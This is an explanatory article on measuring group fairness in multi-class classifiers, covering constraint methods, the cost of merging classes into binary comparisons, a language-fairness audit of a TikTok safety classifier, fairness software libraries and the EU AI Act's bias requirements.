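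The formula amounts to a table of points for each group, with a row per true class and a column per predicted label. Without fairness constraints, a correct label gets one point and a wrong one gets zero, so the best classifier picks the most probable class. Each constraint adds or subtracts points in the cells it covers. The classifier then picks the label with the highest expected score.

Groups A and B show how this works. The classifier gives too many of Group B's emergencies the label "routine", so the formula might subtract 0.4 points for that error in Group B. If both groups have the same number of emergencies, it would add 0.4 points for the same error in Group A. Consider a patient who has a 35% chance of being an emergency, 20% of being urgent and 45% of being routine:

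- If the patient is equally likely to belong to either group, the changes cancel out. "Routine" scores 0.45 and "emergency" 0.35, so the label is "routine".
- If the patient is 90% likely to belong to Group B, the expected change for that error is −0.4 × (0.9 − 0.1), or −0.32 points. "Routine" now scores 0.45 − 0.32 × 0.35 = 0.34, just below "emergency".

The second patient gets a different label because of the group they probably belong to. Zhang and colleagues call their classifier "attribute-blind" because it doesn't need anyone's recorded group to make a decision. But it still estimates the group from other information, so it isn't blind in the ordinary sense. They also give a version that uses the recorded group.

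For demographic parity with a recorded group, the formula closely resembles the shifted probabilities of Denis and colleagues. Their earlier result covers one criterion and two groups, and it assumes that classes essentially never tie. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption by letting the classifier break ties at random.

The formula requires the true probability of every class and group for each person, which nobody knows, so Zhang and colleagues developed two methods that approximate it, one that changes the training and one that adjusts a trained model. They compared these with seven existing methods on datasets of incomes, exam scores and celebrity photographs, and found that theirs generally balanced accuracy and fairness better.

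They also tested whether the methods need randomness, which can give identical patients different labels. Under demographic parity, always choosing the label with the highest probability changed accuracy by at most 0.9 points and the remaining violation by at most 0.011. Unlike Putzel and Lee's method, these methods can avoid random draws with almost no effect on accuracy or fairness.

### How much accuracy do stricter criteria cost?

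How the criteria rank on accuracy depends on the data. In Putzel and Lee's simulations with three groups, demographic parity preserved accuracy best by far. The change in accuracy was 24 points better than under classwise equality of odds, which equalizes recalls and false positive rates, and 8 points better than under either classwise recall parity or equality of the whole matrix.

But the simulated groups had the same class mix, so a classifier could satisfy demographic parity without making any errors, which is impossible when class mixes differ. This probably explains why the order was reversed in the crime data, where the unadjusted model's selection rates differed by up to 38 points. Training for demographic parity reduced accuracy on that data from 47% to 34%, while training for equalized odds reduced it only to 45%.

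Oddly, classwise equality reduced performance the most in the simulations. When groups have the same class mix, making their whole matrices match also makes their false positive rates match, so classwise equality should reduce performance no more than matching the matrices does. The difference was 2 points with two groups, which is within the margin of error, and Putzel and Lee don't explain why it was larger with three.

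The number of classes and groups matters too. Zhang and colleagues expanded their four-class task from celebrity photographs by using more labels to define the classes and groups. They then trained for equalized odds with a tolerance of 0.05:

| Task | Accuracy, unadjusted | Accuracy, changed training | Accuracy, adjusted afterwards | Violation, unadjusted | Violation, changed training | Violation, adjusted afterwards |
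|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 classes, 2 groups | 75.8% | 75.2% | 75.2% | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 8 classes, 4 groups | 63.5% | 58.5% | 60.9% | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 16 classes, 8 groups | 56.3% | 48.9% | 46.4% | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

With four classes and two groups, each method removed more than half of the violation and lowered accuracy by about half a point. With 16 classes and eight groups, accuracy fell by 7 to 10 points, and the violation was still at least five times the tolerance. Some of that violation may be noise, because the criterion covers 2,048 cells in this setting.

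## When is a binary comparison the right one?

Comparing thousands of cells makes little sense if a system's labels lead to only two outcomes. A bank might sort applicants into ten risk grades, then offer everyone above a cut-off the same loan and refuse everyone else. A binary comparison of loans and refusals then describes applicants' outcomes better than a comparison of all ten grades.

### Four labels, two outcomes

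Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, used a binary comparison to audit MTikGuard, a published classifier that screens TikTok videos for child safety. MTikGuard labels each clip "safe", "adult content", "harmful content" or "suicide", based on its images, speech and on-screen text. They wanted to know whether it flags clips equally accurately in different languages. Any label other than "safe" gets a clip flagged, so they merged the other three labels into "flagged" and compared that with "safe".

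They rebuilt the system from its published description and tested it on 790 clips. Their three groups were Vietnamese clips, English clips and clips in which the software couldn't confidently detect a language. Their error rates correspond to these counts:

| Language | Safe clips | Wrongly flagged | Harmful clips | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 142 | 14 (9.9%) | 340 | 16 (4.7%) |
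| English | 46 | 4 (8.7%) | 188 | 4 (2.1%) |
| Not detected | 12 | 2 (16.7%) | 62 | 0 (0%) |

The largest gap was 8 percentage points, between the false positive rates for English clips and clips with no detected language. Subasi and Chudziak had decided to count a gap as real only if it was at least 5 points and passed Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small counts. This gap was large enough but failed the test, with a p-value of 0.59. Only 12 safe clips had no detected language, and if the classifier had wrongly flagged one of them instead of two, the gap would have disappeared. None of the other comparisons was significant either.

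This is weak evidence that the system is fair. If the true rates matched the observed ones, a test with so few clips would detect the difference only about 11% of the time. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the classifier wrongly flagged almost half of the safe clips with no detected language.

Subasi and Chudziak did find a significant difference at an earlier stage, where the system cuts each clip's text to 64 word fragments. The typical Vietnamese clip kept 57% of its text, compared with 76% for the typical English clip, because the software splits Vietnamese into more fragments. They didn't test whether this changes which clips the system flags.

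### What did merging the harmful labels hide?

After the merge, the classifier was right 94.9% of the time. The developers of the original system had reported 89.4% accuracy on the four separate labels. If the rebuilt version was equally accurate on those labels, it made about 84 errors. Only 40 of these mixed up "safe" and "flagged", so the other 44 or so would be harmful clips given the wrong harmful label. This is a rough guess, because the rebuilt system may not perform exactly like the original.

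The merged table counts all those clips as correct. An auditor can't tell from it whether the classifier mistakes Vietnamese clips about suicide for adult content more often than English ones. That doesn't matter if the platform removes every flagged clip, but it would matter if the platform offered crisis support to people who post about suicide and penalized the accounts of people who post adult content.

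Merging also makes the rate of wrongly passed clips harder to interpret, because it averages over three kinds of harm. Suppose the classifier misses 6% of suicide clips and 1% of other harmful clips in every language. If suicide clips make up half of the harmful clips in one language and a fifth in another, the overall miss rates will be 3.5% and 2%, and the gap will come entirely from the mix of clips. The rate of wrongly flagged clips doesn't have this problem here, because "safe" was already a single class.

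An auditor can avoid this by merging the predicted labels but not the true classes. The table for each language would then have four rows and two columns, and show how often the system flags each kind of harmful clip. All flags would still count as the same outcome, but a difference in the mix of harms could no longer create or hide a gap.

### Choosing which labels to protect

Rouzot and colleagues' "sensitive labels" are a compromise between merging classes and constraining all of them. The classifier keeps all its labels, but the developer applies fairness constraints only to a chosen subset. Rouzot and colleagues argue that constraining every label isn't always necessary and can make the classifier perform worse.

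A hospital could make "emergency" its only sensitive label and require equal recall for emergencies, while allowing some difference in recall for routine patients. A developer can also choose several sensitive labels, each of which must meet the constraint separately. Checking each label separately can reveal gaps that merging hides. The bank that approved 60% of each group looked fair when all approvals counted as one outcome, because one group's extra micro-loans made up for its having fewer premium lines. If "premium line" were a sensitive label, the ten-point gap in premium lines would violate the constraint.

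The constraints still compare each sensitive label with all the others combined, so they don't control which wrong label people get. Groups A and B in the triage example would meet the constraints even if all three labels were sensitive. Rouzot and colleagues' version of equalized odds also uses the one-vs-rest false positive rate, which can differ between groups just because their class mixes differ.

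Their experiments offer little guidance on how to choose the labels. On the wine data, they made "medium" quality the only sensitive label, although a medium rating has no great impact on anyone's life. On data about customers sorted into four anonymous categories, they made all four sensitive in the main experiments. Those experiments used one set of sensitive labels per dataset, so they don't show how much accuracy a developer gains by protecting fewer labels.

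### More people per cell and simpler tests

Some auditors prefer binary metrics even when a system's labels lead to more than two outcomes, partly because small cells give noisy rates. Merging three classes of equal size triples the number of people behind each rate and reduces the margin of error by about 42%. In the moderation audit, splitting the 62 harmful clips with no detected language by type of harm would have left about 21 per class if the three harms were equally common. But merging couldn't enlarge the most problematic cell, the 12 safe clips, because they already formed a single class.

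Reports are also simpler with two classes. Subasi and Chudziak needed six tests to compare two error rates between three pairs of groups. With four labels there are 12 kinds of error, so testing each one would have taken 36 tests and required a stricter significance threshold.

Established software can also estimate the uncertainty of binary metrics. *FAIRMETRICS* (Smith, Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) presents an R package that calculates confidence intervals for gaps and ratios between two groups. The package accepts only two classes. Its name is easy to confuse with FairMetrics, the multi-class Python library by Grazioso and colleagues.

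Smith and colleagues say their restriction "reflects standard practice in the fairness literature" and give three reasons for it. The first is that "binary classification remains prevalent in many high-stakes applications", such as loan approval, hiring and disease screening. The second is that group fairness is the most widely used framework for binary tasks. The third is that researchers have reached "no clear consensus" on how to measure group fairness when a sensitive attribute has three or more values.

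The first reason is a good one for a task that really has two outcomes, but it doesn't justify turning a three-class task into a binary one. The second explains why a binary tool is useful but not why a multi-class tool would be less useful. The third is about the number of groups, not the number of classes.

In the package's example, a model predicts whether hospital patients with respiratory failure will die within 28 days, which is a naturally binary task. The model missed 38% of the deaths among women and 62% among men. The confidence interval for this 24-point gap runs from 9 to 39 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Precision was 62% for women and 66% for men, but the interval for that gap includes zero.

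The package estimates these intervals by resampling the data. An auditor can do the same for a single cell of a multi-class confusion matrix, so convenience is a better reason to use binary metrics than statistical difficulty. Resampling still requires enough people in the cell, and scores that combine many gaps need a correction for noise.

### What does common software calculate?

An auditor who relies on ready-made functions may make a binary comparison by default. AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), a widely used open-source toolkit, has a function called "one_vs_rest". Despite the name, it compares one group of people with everyone else, not one class with all the others. Its example divides bank customers into four groups by sex and age and compares each group with the other three, with "good" credit as the only positive label. Running this function on a three-class task therefore doesn't produce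 a one-vs-rest table for each class.

The toolkit's basic data format for classification also has one favorable and one unfavorable label. A separate format for multi-class data exists, but in January 2023 a user asked on AIF360's *Issues* page which fairness metric to use with it. The same user asked that month about using the toolkit's bias-reduction methods with more than two classes.

TorchMetrics' *Group Fairness* documentation covers only binary classification, with any number of groups. The main function finds the groups with the lowest and highest selection rates or recalls and divides the lower rate by the higher one. If recall for emergencies is 50% in one group and 90% in another, the result is 0.56. To audit a three-class system, the user has to convert the labels to "this class or not" and run the function once per class.

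Holistic AI's library has four multi-class metrics, which compare the groups' selection rates, their whole confusion matrices, the averages of those matrices over their rows, or only the matrices' diagonals. The user can report either the average or the largest distance between groups. For Groups A and B, only the metric for whole matrices would be nonzero. Six of the nine cells differ by 0.30 and the other three match, so the average difference is 0.20.

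The documentation's rule that values below 0.1 count as fair becomes meaningless with many classes. Each row of a confusion matrix adds up to one, so the absolute differences between two groups in a row can't add up to more than two. If the distance is a plain average over all the cells, as the documentation suggests, it can't exceed 2/K for K classes. With the 28 occupations in the biography data, the highest possible score is 0.07, so even a classifier that got everyone in one group right and everyone in the other wrong would count as fair.

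### What does the law require?

The EU AI Act leaves open the choice between binary and multi-class metrics. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The article doesn't specify a fairness metric or a set of classes, so Grazioso and colleagues conclude that a provider could formally comply by using a binary assessment even if the system has many classes.

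These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers need weren't ready. The new dates depend on the type of system:

- 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed high-risk use, such as hiring, credit scoring or emergency patient triage.
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

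The amendment left the duty to examine data for bias unchanged, but it made some audits easier. Auditors often need to know people's ethnicity or health status, which EU law treats as specially protected data. Article 4a now lets providers and deployers of any AI system use such data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. They can do this only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't be enough. Previously, the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems.

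The EU's rule on indirect discrimination covers disadvantages that a practice *would* cause, so an auditor can look for them before anyone has been harmed. But someone first has to decide which outcomes to compare.

Grazioso and colleagues argue that merging classes changes this comparison. In the bank example, counting all approvals as one outcome treats a micro-loan for a Group 2 applicant as equal to a premium line for a Group 1 applicant. Both groups have a 60% approval rate, so neither is at a statistical disadvantage. But if the outcome is "premium line", 15% of Group 1 gets it and only 5% of Group 2 does.

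Even then, the figures wouldn't prove discrimination. A court would have to decide whether fewer premium lines amount to the "particular disadvantage" that the law requires and, if so, whether the bank could justify it, for example as a necessary way to limit defaults. Keeping all the bank's classes doesn't remove the need for judgment, because the bank chose those classes and could put a generous loan and a poor one under the same label. No metric based on the labels would then show who received which.

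### When are two outcomes equivalent?

Merging classes is justified only if everyone affected would regard the merged outcomes as equivalent. This includes the people who receive the labels, those who act on them, and anyone else who bears the consequences of a mistake.

A bank that offers every approved applicant the same loan on the same terms passes this test for its approved risk grades. A bank that offers some approved applicants micro-loans and others premium credit lines fails it. A hospital that merges "urgent" and "routine" into "not an emergency" also fails it, because an urgent patient would object to waiting as long as a routine one.

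Whether a binary comparison is right for the moderation system depends on what happens after a clip is flagged. If the platform removes every flagged clip and does nothing else, the creator loses the same thing whichever harmful label the clip received, and viewers are equally protected, so the auditor can combine the harmful labels. If some labels also lead to a suspended account or an offer of help, the auditor should keep them separate.

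A binary comparison can also be right for some true classes but not others. In that case the auditor can use a label mapping like the one that merged "urgent" and "emergency" for routine patients only.
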